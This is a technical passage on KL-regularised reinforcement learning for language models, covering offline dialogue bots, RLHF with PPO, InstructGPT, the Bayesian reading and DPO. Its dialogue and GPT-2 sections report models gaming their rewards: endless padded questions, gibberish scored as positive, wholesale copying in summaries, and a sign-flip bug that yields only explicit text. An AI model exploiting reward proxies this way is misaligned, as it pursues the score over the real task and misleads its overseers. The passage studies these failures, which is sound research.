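Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite ranking on harder games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They call the dialogue version of BCQ naive and replace its sampling with a threshold, so that the agent considers only actions at least 0.3 times as probable as the most probable one. They trained the algorithms on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps of play by a single partly trained agent. The threshold version beat every other method on all nine. KL control often started well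 and then failed as its value estimates diverged, although it performed well on the two games where they stayed stable.

The setting may explain some of this. The reference was a model of the game data that did not build on a large pretrained network, and the discount factor was 0.99 instead of 0.5. A constant error per step can add up to 100 times its size at 0.99, but only to twice its size at 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues concede that more tuning might have kept KL control stable. On most games, their method only matched the agent that generated the data, once that agent's random moves were removed, which they describe as closer to robust imitation. The dialogue studies never tested the threshold version.

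### Two trials with human raters

To collect conversations, the researchers put online more than 40 dialogue models with various architectures and training data. People chatted with them freely and could vote individual replies up or down. For the 2019 study, the researchers trained on 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a bot's reply. In the evaluation, 90 new participants talked to the finished bots and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for possible totals of 5 to 35. KL-control Ψ, which uses the soft backup, scored 14.67, compared with 11.91 for Batch Q, which is ordinary Q-learning on the same data, and 10.58 for DBCQ.

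For the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues gathered 46,061 exchanges and removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs, leaving 45,179. They also dropped some extra layers that had helped the earlier pretrained model track sentiment and meaning. This time, 80 people rated the models. KL-control Q, which adds both KL terms to the reward but keeps the ordinary maximum, scored 12.18, while Batch Q scored 8.70. The anchored models' advantage over Batch Q and DBCQ was statistically significant.

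| Model | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, untouched | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Batch Q with dropout bound | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 1 to 2 points either side of each total. The two anchored learners ranked in opposite order in the two studies, so the ratings don't show that the soft backup helped. The dropout bound made little difference on its own. Its gain of 0.7 in 2020 was within the margin of error, and its apparent loss in 2019 may be a misprint, because the five ratings for Batch Q add up to 10.92, not 11.91.

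In both years, raters preferred the original pretrained model to every bot in the table that had learned from the conversations. It beat the best anchored bot by about 4 points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The 2019 study mentions the lack of improvement only in a footnote. Judging by these ratings, the anchor made offline learning much less harmful but did not make it worthwhile.

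The anchored bots improved what their rewards measured. In 2020, KL-control Ψ drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the pretrained model did, but it had a lower vote score and lower ratings on all five qualities.

Diversity fell most, from 4.05 for the pretrained model to 2.65 for KL-control Q, and the trained bots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the bots kept to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. They also doubt that their rewards cover everything that makes a conversation good.

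The KL penalty does little to stop such narrowing. A bot that limits itself to conversations that originally had a combined probability of one tenth incurs a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At c = 2, ignoring discounting, an extra 4.6 units of reward over the whole conversation offset this penalty. A further experiment supports the explanation based on repetition, since a bot trained only to avoid repeating itself scored 15.48, close to the untouched model's 16.03. All eight bots trained on a single reward scored above the 11.30 that KL-control Ψ achieved with the combined rewards, although different raters may have judged the two groups.

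### Endless questions and good cheer

The combined reward had eight parts. Four depended on the bot's own words: they encouraged positive sentiment and questions, and discouraged repetition. The other four measured the user's laughter and sentiment, and how closely the bot's reply resembled the user's message.

The reward for questions was easy to exploit because a reply earned 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark. Batch Q asked a question at every turn and filled every sentence to the maximum length, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Its divergence from the pretrained model grew quickly and kept growing during training. With the KL penalty, divergence stayed lower and the bot used plausible language. In a sample conversation, it wished the user a great day and talked about being excited to meet new people.

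The reward still made the anchored bots more polite, supportive and cheerful. The researchers noticed this after training and devised counts of stock phrases to measure it. Bots that learned to make users laugh were especially cheerful. Friendly phrases are common in ordinary conversation, so a dialogue model gives them a fairly high probability, and the penalty for using them more often is small.

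*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a similar effect in a modern chat model optimised for the predicted probability that a user would react to a response with "Love". Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%, because the researchers had made sure beforehand that the reward hardly depended on length.

### Votes or reactions

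Jaques and colleagues hoped to replace manual votes with implicit signals in users' replies. Voting interrupts a conversation and few users do it often, but every reply carries some sentiment. In their 2019 paper, the bot trained on user sentiment had a total rating of 15.40, compared with 13.00 for the one trained on votes. In their 2020 paper, the ratings were 14.40 for sentiment and 14.53 for votes. The 2020 paper still concludes that implicit signals do better, although its total ratings show no such difference.

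The paper has better evidence that the votes were a weak training signal. The bot that learned from votes received slightly fewer upvotes than average in both studies, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to how rarely users voted. Votes were still useful for choosing the rewards. The researchers computed about 30 candidate measures and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length was not, although earlier work had treated it as a sign of engagement.

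Learning from users' reactions remains difficult with larger models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted implicit feedback from two large collections of chatbot logs. Using the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### How later methods moved the anchor

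In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) objected that Way Off-Policy learning must query a separate language model throughout training, which adds complexity and another source of error. Their method, ILQL, avoids this by applying the anchor only when the model generates text.

Its value network learns only from words in the data. It estimates a state's value, V, by fitting it to the estimated values of the words that occur there, with a heavier penalty when V is too low than when it is too high. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the data and are worth 0 and 1. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, V is 0.9, which is close to the maximum, and the calculation uses no untested words. An additional loss lowers the values of untested words.

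To generate a reply, ILQL multiplies each word's probability under a language model fine-tuned on the dataset by the exponential of the word's scaled advantage, Q − V, much as G-learning did in Sequence Tutor.

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on a game in which the bot asks questions to identify an image. The bot lost a point for each turn until the image could be identified, and two points whenever the answer was yes or no. ILQL scored −5.57, and a simpler method, which estimates the value of the behaviour in the data and improves on that behaviour once, scored −5.91. Their adaptation of Ψ-learning, the anchored learner, scored −10.05, barely better than the −10.85 from plain fine-tuning on the data.

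These two successors are still in use. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ILQL as one of two popular approaches to offline training of language models. The other approach trains a network to predict the discounted reward that actually followed each word in the data. Its targets contain no estimates of later values, so they cannot be inflated by taking a maximum over such estimates.

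*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of models that write code, uses policy gradients on fixed data instead of value learning, partly because Snell and colleagues had found that extracting a policy from learned values was unstable. It assumes that a model pretrained on human code is close to the human programs in the dataset, so learning from them is almost like learning from its own output. The dialogue researchers could not have assumed this, because their data came from dozens of bots that differed considerably from the one being trained.

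Recent theory supports combining an anchor with pessimism when the penalty is weak. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy takes one main action half the time and spreads the other half over many rare actions. The main action succeeds with probability ¾, and each rare action succeeds with probability ½. The dataset contains each rare action about once, so by chance some of them succeed every time they appear.

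As a simplified illustration, suppose success is worth 1, the lucky actions hold 7% of the reference probability, and the learner values the other rare actions at 0. The KL-optimal policy for these estimates gives the lucky actions 11% of the probability when β = 1 and more than 99.9% when β = 0.025. Each lucky action is rare under the reference, but together they are common enough that a weak penalty offers no protection. More data do not help in Liu's construction, because the number of rare actions grows with the dataset. A learner does approach the optimum if it subtracts a margin from every estimate, with larger margins where there are fewer samples. Liu leaves open whether such pessimism is also necessary when β is large.

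## From KL control to reinforcement learning from human feedback

KL control reached large language models in September 2019, shortly after the first dialogue experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, the company's text generator. They say they follow the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues in using a KL constraint to keep the fine-tuned model from drifting too far from the pretrained one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also credits Jaques, though it describes the 2017 work as being about dialogue rather than melodies and molecules.

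Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks that only human judgement can define. A short program can count repeated notes, but it can't measure how vivid a paragraph is. So they learned the reward from people's choices, as several of them had already done to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games.

### A reward model fitted to choices among four

The main model had 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In two style tasks, it continued book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 more tokens. The goal was a happy continuation in one task and a vividly descriptive one in the other. In two summarisation tasks, it condensed news articles or Reddit posts. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of books. In every task, they also lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.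 The resulting model, ρ, was both the starting point for training and the fixed reference.

Labellers saw four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted over time. The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' choices probable, where the probability that output b wins is

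exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ exp(r(x, y_i))

and the sum runs over the four outputs. If one output scores 1 and the others score 0, the model gives it a 48% chance of being chosen. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled r to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over outputs from ρ. A reward of 2 therefore means two standard deviations better than the reference's average output.

The policy π starts as a copy of ρ and trains on the modified reward

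R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The second term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is β × KL(π||ρ), so the objective is that of KL control with a learned reward. PPO, a clipped policy-gradient method, optimised it over 2 million outputs with no discounting.

### Choosing the distance instead of the price

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust:

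e = (KL(π||ρ) − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the current divergence is 13 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.3, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the divergence were 9, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. At the start of training the policy equals the reference and the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% per step until the divergence approaches the target. Because β can rise by at most 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

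*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* had adjusted β more crudely, by doubling or halving it, and measured divergence from the previous policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured divergence from the starting model. Their controller also resembles relative entropy policy search, where the user picks a bound that determines the penalty strength, but that bound limits a single round, while their target applies to the whole of training.

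The KL target was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for happiness. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, so a typical token in the output is 1.5 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. The whole continuation is about 22,000 times as probable.

### Three reasons for one penalty

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and is part of the task definition in the style tasks.

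The −β log π term in the modified reward provides the entropy bonus, which favours varied outputs. Jaques and colleagues also wanted varied melodies and dialogue.

Using the penalty to keep the reward model valid is similar to using it in offline dialogue training, where a value network gave unreliable estimates for replies that the dataset hardly contained. A reward model may likewise give unreliable scores to text unlike the text that people compared. The penalty suits this problem better than the earlier one, because the compared outputs initially came from ρ itself, so divergence from ρ measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. In the dialogue studies, the data came from more than 40 different bots, so staying near one pretrained model only indirectly kept the policy near the data.

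Another remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried this, retraining 19 times during a run. It made no real difference to the style tasks. In summarisation, labellers preferred the resulting model to one whose comparisons all came from the original model about 65% of the time, though the researchers warn that results varied considerably between runs.

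*Sequence Tutor* had been built around the third purpose, in which the pretrained network supplies what the reward leaves out. Labellers judged happiness or descriptiveness, and the researchers relied on the KL term to encourage coherence and keep the text on topic.

Two earlier reasons for using a KL penalty don't apply to RLHF with PPO. Todorov used the penalty to get a Bellman equation he could solve, but PPO improves the policy by trial and error and never solves that equation. G-learning used it to correct over-estimated action values, but PPO doesn't need this correction because it doesn't take a maximum over action values.

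### Happy endings, gibberish and a reversed sign

To test the method against a known reward, the researchers replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The true reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, training on a learned reward model achieved nearly the same true reward as training on the classifier directly.

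Because the reward was known, they could also estimate the best possible reward at each divergence, using a smaller model of 124 million parameters. They drew many continuations from ρ and reweighted them by exp(reward/β), the exponential tilting of earlier sections. As divergence increases, the best possible reward rises and the text becomes less natural. After 2 million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the estimated best at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at moderate divergences, because good outcomes far from the reference almost never appear in samples from it. The same problem limited Kappen's simulations of uncontrolled particles.

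With the penalty removed, the policy produced gibberish. It continued three unrelated passages with the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such texts an average score of about 8, or 99.97% confidence that they were positive. Replacing the KL term with an entropy bonus made the nonsense more varied but no more readable. The log ρ half of the penalty must therefore be what keeps text natural, since the −log π half can't do so by itself. *Sequence Tutor* had rewarded log-probability under the prior without an entropy term, and its melodies stayed musical.

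With real labellers, 5,000 comparisons were enough for both style tasks.

| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons, against | Happy | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |

Each figure is the share of 1,024 book excerpts on which a majority of three labellers preferred the 5,000-comparison model. The labellers came from the same company that supplied the training comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues point out that such a test shows only that the model learned to please those labellers. The samples also look alike. In a scene where three nervous visitors enter a police station, all three published continuations have the officer smiling at them. Smiles are common in fiction, so adding one incurs only a small penalty, as did the friendly phrases that the dialogue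 bots adopted.

Summarisation went less well. Whole sentences copied from the source made up 71% of the trained model's output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the labellers' preferences sometimes differed from the researchers'. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but were told nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.

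The KL penalty did little to prevent copying because the starting model already copied occasionally. It began 1.3% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, and training raised this to 28.3%. An increase of that size can add as little as 0.64 nats of KL divergence. At the β of 0.03 used for Reddit, the penalty for that divergence is only 0.02 standard deviations of reward.

A programming error reported by Ziegler and colleagues illustrates how the KL penalty keeps text readable while the reward determines which readable text the model writes. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. They say this would normally have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, and the net effect was that the model stayed close to natural language. It was therefore trained to write fluent text that labellers would dislike. Because labellers had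 been told to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, the model learned to write only such passages, whatever the prompt.

### What changed between Sequence Tutor and RLHF

*Sequence Tutor* and its dialogue successor learned a value for every possible next token and derived the policy from those values. In PPO, the language model is itself the policy. It generates complete outputs, and a value network predicts the remaining reward after each prefix. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. Errors in the value network make this signal noisier or biased, but PPO never has to take the maximum of 50,257 value estimates. It also avoids a problem with G-learning in *Sequence Tutor*, which began by treating pretrained outputs as action values and so counted the reference twice.

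The drawback is that the policy has to keep generating new text, whereas value learning could reuse old melodies or recorded conversations. This was practical for Ziegler and colleagues because their reward model scored new text automatically. Some later work has returned to action values, including *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which learns them for individual tokens.

The reward also shifted from handwritten measures to human judgements. *Sequence Tutor* used handwritten rules, and the dialogue bots of *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* learned mainly from handwritten measures rather than users' rare votes. Ziegler and colleagues paid people to compare outputs and trained a network to predict their judgements of new text. Trained on 5,000 comparisons, the network scored 2 million continuations during training, or 400 per comparison.

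The timing of rewards also differs. Most of the melody rules could reward or penalise a note as soon as it was played. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished output, although the KL penalty still applies at each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual method, which adds the score to the last token's reward and subtracts β times the log ratio from every token's reward. Suppose a three-token response scores 1.5, β is 0.1 and the log ratios are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.5. The tokens then receive rewards of −0.07, 0.02 and 1.45. These sum to 1.40, which is the score minus 0.1 times the total log ratio.

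A reward at the end makes discounting impractical. With the melody network's discount factor of 0.5, the score of a 24-token continuation would shrink by a factor of more than 8 million before it reached the first token. Ziegler and colleagues used no discount, and neither did their successors. Without a discount, Todorov's formula for whole trajectories again holds exactly.

### Two anchors at once

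RLHF with PPO compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself. The KL penalty compares it with the starting model, which stays fixed. PPO's clipping compares it with the policy that generated the current batch of text, so this reference changes with each batch, as it does in relative entropy policy search.

Suppose a token has probability 0.10 and turns out to be better than expected. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO's objective gives no further benefit for raising the probability above 0.12. If the next batch starts from 0.12, the limit becomes 0.144, and after ten batches the probability could reach 0.62. Clipping therefore limits the change the objective rewards in each batch, but not the total change over many batches. The KL penalty always compares the token's current probability with its original 0.10, so at 0.62 the penalty is 1.8β each time the token appears.

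PPO needs clipping because it takes several gradient steps on text that an older policy wrote, and that text becomes unreliable for training if the policy moves too far. On seven simulated robot tasks, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on how far the policy moves, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping has no effect once the policy stops changing, because the old and current policies are then the same. Unlike the KL penalty, it therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

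*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the KL penalty a trust-region penalty. The label can mislead because trust regions in earlier reinforcement learning move with the policy, as PPO's clipping does.

### Better summaries from a better starting point

The next large experiment was also on summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and cited the 2019 dialogue paper for their KL term. They first fine-tuned each model on Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then used the resulting supervised model as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the KL term.

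The change had precedents in the 2019 work. The reference model for the style tasks was also trained on books, though not on examples of happy or descriptive continuations. In a side experiment, Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model trained on human summaries, and whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Their labellers still preferred the copying version, which was more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues made a task-trained reference their standard setup, so the penalty for diverging from it discouraged bad summaries as well as unnatural English.

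They also changed how they worked with labellers, collecting comparisons in large batches, training labellers closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking how often the labellers agreed with them. The reward model learned from pairs of summaries, and the difference between two scores is the log odds that people prefer one summary to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. With β at 0.05, a reward increase of 1 offsets 20 nats of divergence.

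The policy and the value function were separate networks because, with shared parameters, updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. This precaution was evidently still needed with the KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the advantage. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also varied β and found that optimising too much against the reward model made summaries worse.

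### InstructGPT and the limits of the penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked models' outputs on others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, fitted a reward model to the rankings and ran PPO with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. They called the result InstructGPT.

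| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Reference | GPT-2, with extra training on books for style tasks | Model fine-tuned on human summaries | Model fine-tuned on demonstrations, with some pretraining text |
| Human judgement | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
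| β | Adaptive, or fixed at 0.03 or 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Stated purpose of the penalty | Entropy, valid rewards, coherence and topicality | Entropy, valid rewards | Limit overoptimisation of the reward model |

The number of stated purposes for the KL penalty fell from three to one. The 2019 study relied on the penalty to keep text coherent because labellers judged only style. By 2020 labellers judged whole summaries, so a sensible reward model should already give incoherent ones lower scores. The values of β can't be compared directly across all three studies because Ziegler and colleagues measured reward in standard deviations, while the other two studies measured it in log odds.

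Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. Much of this improvement came before reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT still won about 73% of comparisons against the supervised fine-tuned model.

Ouyang and colleagues also used human ratings to compare penalty strengths. Removing the penalty or setting β to 2 gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, an improvement with a 73% chance of being preferred offsets 50 nats of KL divergence, so the most useful penalty was quite weak compared with those in the melody and molecule experiments.

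It was too weak to preserve everything GPT-3 had learned. PPO lowered scores on several public tests, a side effect that the researchers call an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing in updates that raise the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. These are the results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty and pretraining text |
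|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. The test used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, also reduced reward sharply.

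Two features of the penalty may explain why. It measures divergence only on responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it puts little direct restriction on how the model answers a reading test. It also does little to stop the policy from dropping text that is common under the reference model, an omission that the loss on pretraining text penalises most. *Sequence Tutor* relied on KL control to retain what a network had learned from data, but InstructGPT needed further training on pretraining text.

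*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the summarisation work with Pythia, a family of openly available models. Most later implementations have dropped the adaptive controller, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which sets β at 0.05. Lowering β to 0.0325 helped in its experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but not in those with smaller reward models. This may be because larger reward models remain reliable further from the reference, so the policy needs less protection from their mistakes.

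## What the anchored objective asks of a language model at its optimum

PPO improves a language model by trial and error, but Todorov's equations give an exact solution to the objective that PPO optimises. They apply to text without adjustment because choosing the next-token distribution also sets the next-state distribution, and because Han and Hu's formulation has no discounting.

### How the first token anticipates the reward

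Let r be the score of a finished response, and let its desirability be z = exp(r/β). For an unfinished prefix, the linear equation is

z(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) × z(prefix + token)

where p is the reference model and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Applied repeatedly, as with Todorov's trajectories, this gives

z(prefix) = average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the prefix

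Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive the same average from the soft backup. The optimal policy is then

π*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × z(prefix + token) / z(prefix)

If we multiply these probabilities over a whole response, every intermediate z cancels, leaving p(response) × exp(r/β) / z(prompt). Tilting whole responses therefore gives the same policy as tilting one token at a time.

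Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either a or b. Under the reference, the first token is b with probability 0.2, and the second is a or b with equal probability. The response "bb" earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for "bb" and 1 for everything else. The desirability is therefore 4.19 after a first b, 1 after a first a, and 0.2 × 4.19 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.64 at the start. The optimal probability of a first b is 0.2 × 4.19/1.64 = 0.51.

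| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token is b | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.9996 |
| Second token is b, after a first b | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Response is "bb" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |

The first b earns no reward by itself, but its probability rises because the model can still get the reward after writing it. If only the second token's distribution were tilted, the model would write "bb" 18% of the time at β = 0.5, instead of 45%.

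With a real vocabulary, there are too many completions to compute the average exactly, and estimating it by sampling has the same difficulty Kappen had with uncontrolled particles. Suppose one completion in a million gets a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and β is 0.05. The rare completion has a desirability of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the true average is about 486. But a sample of a thousand completions will miss it 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of 1.

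*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) avoids this difficulty by treating the language model as a Markov chain over tokens and the reward as a sum over adjacent pairs of tokens. Under those assumptions, z has only one value per token at each position, and each step back from the end is a matrix multiplication, as in Todorov's problems with a fixed horizon. Few rewards of practical interest can be written as such a sum. For instance, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct can depend on two lines a page apart.

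### Posterior or reward maximiser

As in Todorov's problems, the optimal policy is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand RLHF, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for it.

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, and even a reward that captured human preferences exactly would still favour a model that wrote the same excellent text every time. They concede that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary. But a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that compare several sampled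 outputs often improve on the single most likely one.

For the penalised objective, they condition on an imaginary event, as Rawlik and colleagues did. Here the event is "this text is acceptable", with probability exp(r) when r is negative. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then conditioning the reference model on the event produces inoffensive text in the reference's own proportions. More generally, let π* be the posterior, which is proportional to p × exp(r/β), and let Z be its normalising constant. Then

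expected reward − β × KL(π||p) = β log Z − β × KL(π||π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so improving the objective is the same as reducing the divergence from the posterior, which is a form of variational inference.

Treating the optimum as a target distribution separates two decisions that reinforcement learning combines, which distribution the model should have and how to approximate it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target could be the reference model's distribution with every response containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A program can sample from this target without any training by generating responses from the reference model and discarding those that contain a swear word. If a system behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and each fault needs a different fix.

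Korbak and colleagues also cite what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without a KL penalty makes text degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs comparably to RLHF. They conclude that the success comes from the divergence rather than from reward maximisation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) presents RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution.

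The argument shows that a model trained this way need not collapse onto one text. It does not show that the reward matters less than the divergence, because a scoring function still helps to define the target in methods like Generative Distributional Control. The Bayesian form also excludes very few policies. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same texts as the reference p is the posterior for the reward β × log(π/p). This includes models that write "bb" 45% of the time and models that write it 99.96% of the time.

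When r is a log-probability, β = 1 is the natural choice, because exp(r) is then the likelihood. Setting β to 0.1 raises that likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all found the text acceptable. At the 0.02 used for InstructGPT, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, if training reaches the optimum. A policy this sensitive to reward is hard to distinguish from a reward maximiser, except where scores tie.

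Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings and doesn't yet explain why expected reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed form suggests one explanation. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 × KL).

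### Reading a reward from a policy

The fact that every such policy is optimal for some reward weakens the Bayesian argument, but it also has a practical use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually called DPO, trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method starts by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward:

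r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Z(x) is the desirability of the prompt, which nobody can compute for a real model. But when people compare two responses to the same prompt, the reward model uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels.

In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of "bb" from 0.10 to 0.45 and lowers that of "aa" from 0.40 to 0.24. The scaled log ratios are 0.5 × ln(0.451/0.10) = 0.75 and 0.5 × ln(0.244/0.40) = −0.25. They differ by 1, which is the true difference in reward.

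DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and adjusts it until these differences predict people's choices. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/p(y₂|x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. The reference model and β are still there, but the KL penalty has become part of the definition of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning.

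Because the loss depends only on a difference, quite different policies can have the same loss. Suppose two responses both start with probability 0.10. Doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the rejected one's changes the log ratio between them by ln 4. Halving the preferred response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth changes the log ratio by the same amount, but leaves more probability for responses that nobody has compared. Zhou and colleagues observed a severe case in a task of finding a path through a small graph, where DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected paths and accuracy fell to zero.

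The formula can also be read one token at a time. With reward only at the end, the value of choosing a token equals the soft value of the prefix it produces, so

β log( π*(token | prefix) / p(token | prefix) ) = V(prefix + token) − V(prefix), where V = β log z

At the last token, the score r replaces the next prefix's value. In the example, V is 0.25 at the start and 0.72 after the first b, and the final reward is 1. The first b is therefore credited with 0.47 and the second with 0.28, which add up to the 0.75 found for the whole response. A policy trained only on judgements of complete responses thus contains an estimate of how much each token contributed.

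*From r to Q* (2024) proves the general result that reward functions and optimal action-value functions correspond one-to-one in this deterministic tree of prefixes. The proof works backwards from the finished responses. At the first token it reaches where two reward functions differ, the later values are equal, so the action values at that token must differ. The language model can therefore be treated as an action-value function, as *Sequence Tutor* treated its Ψ-network, although DPO learns this function without Q-learning.

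### Steering a frozen model with values

A third use of the closed form leaves the language model unchanged. A second network, often a smaller one, supplies token values that reweight the model's probabilities during generation, as in ILQL. *Collab* (2025) formulates this kind of decoding as a KL-regularised problem over prefixes and tokens.

The method gives the optimal policy only if the network estimates the right value. According to Zhou and colleagues, two earlier methods, controlled decoding and value-augmented sampling, use the average reward of the reference model's completions as the value. The optimal policy instead depends on β log of the average of exp(reward/β), which gives much more weight to the completions with the highest reward.

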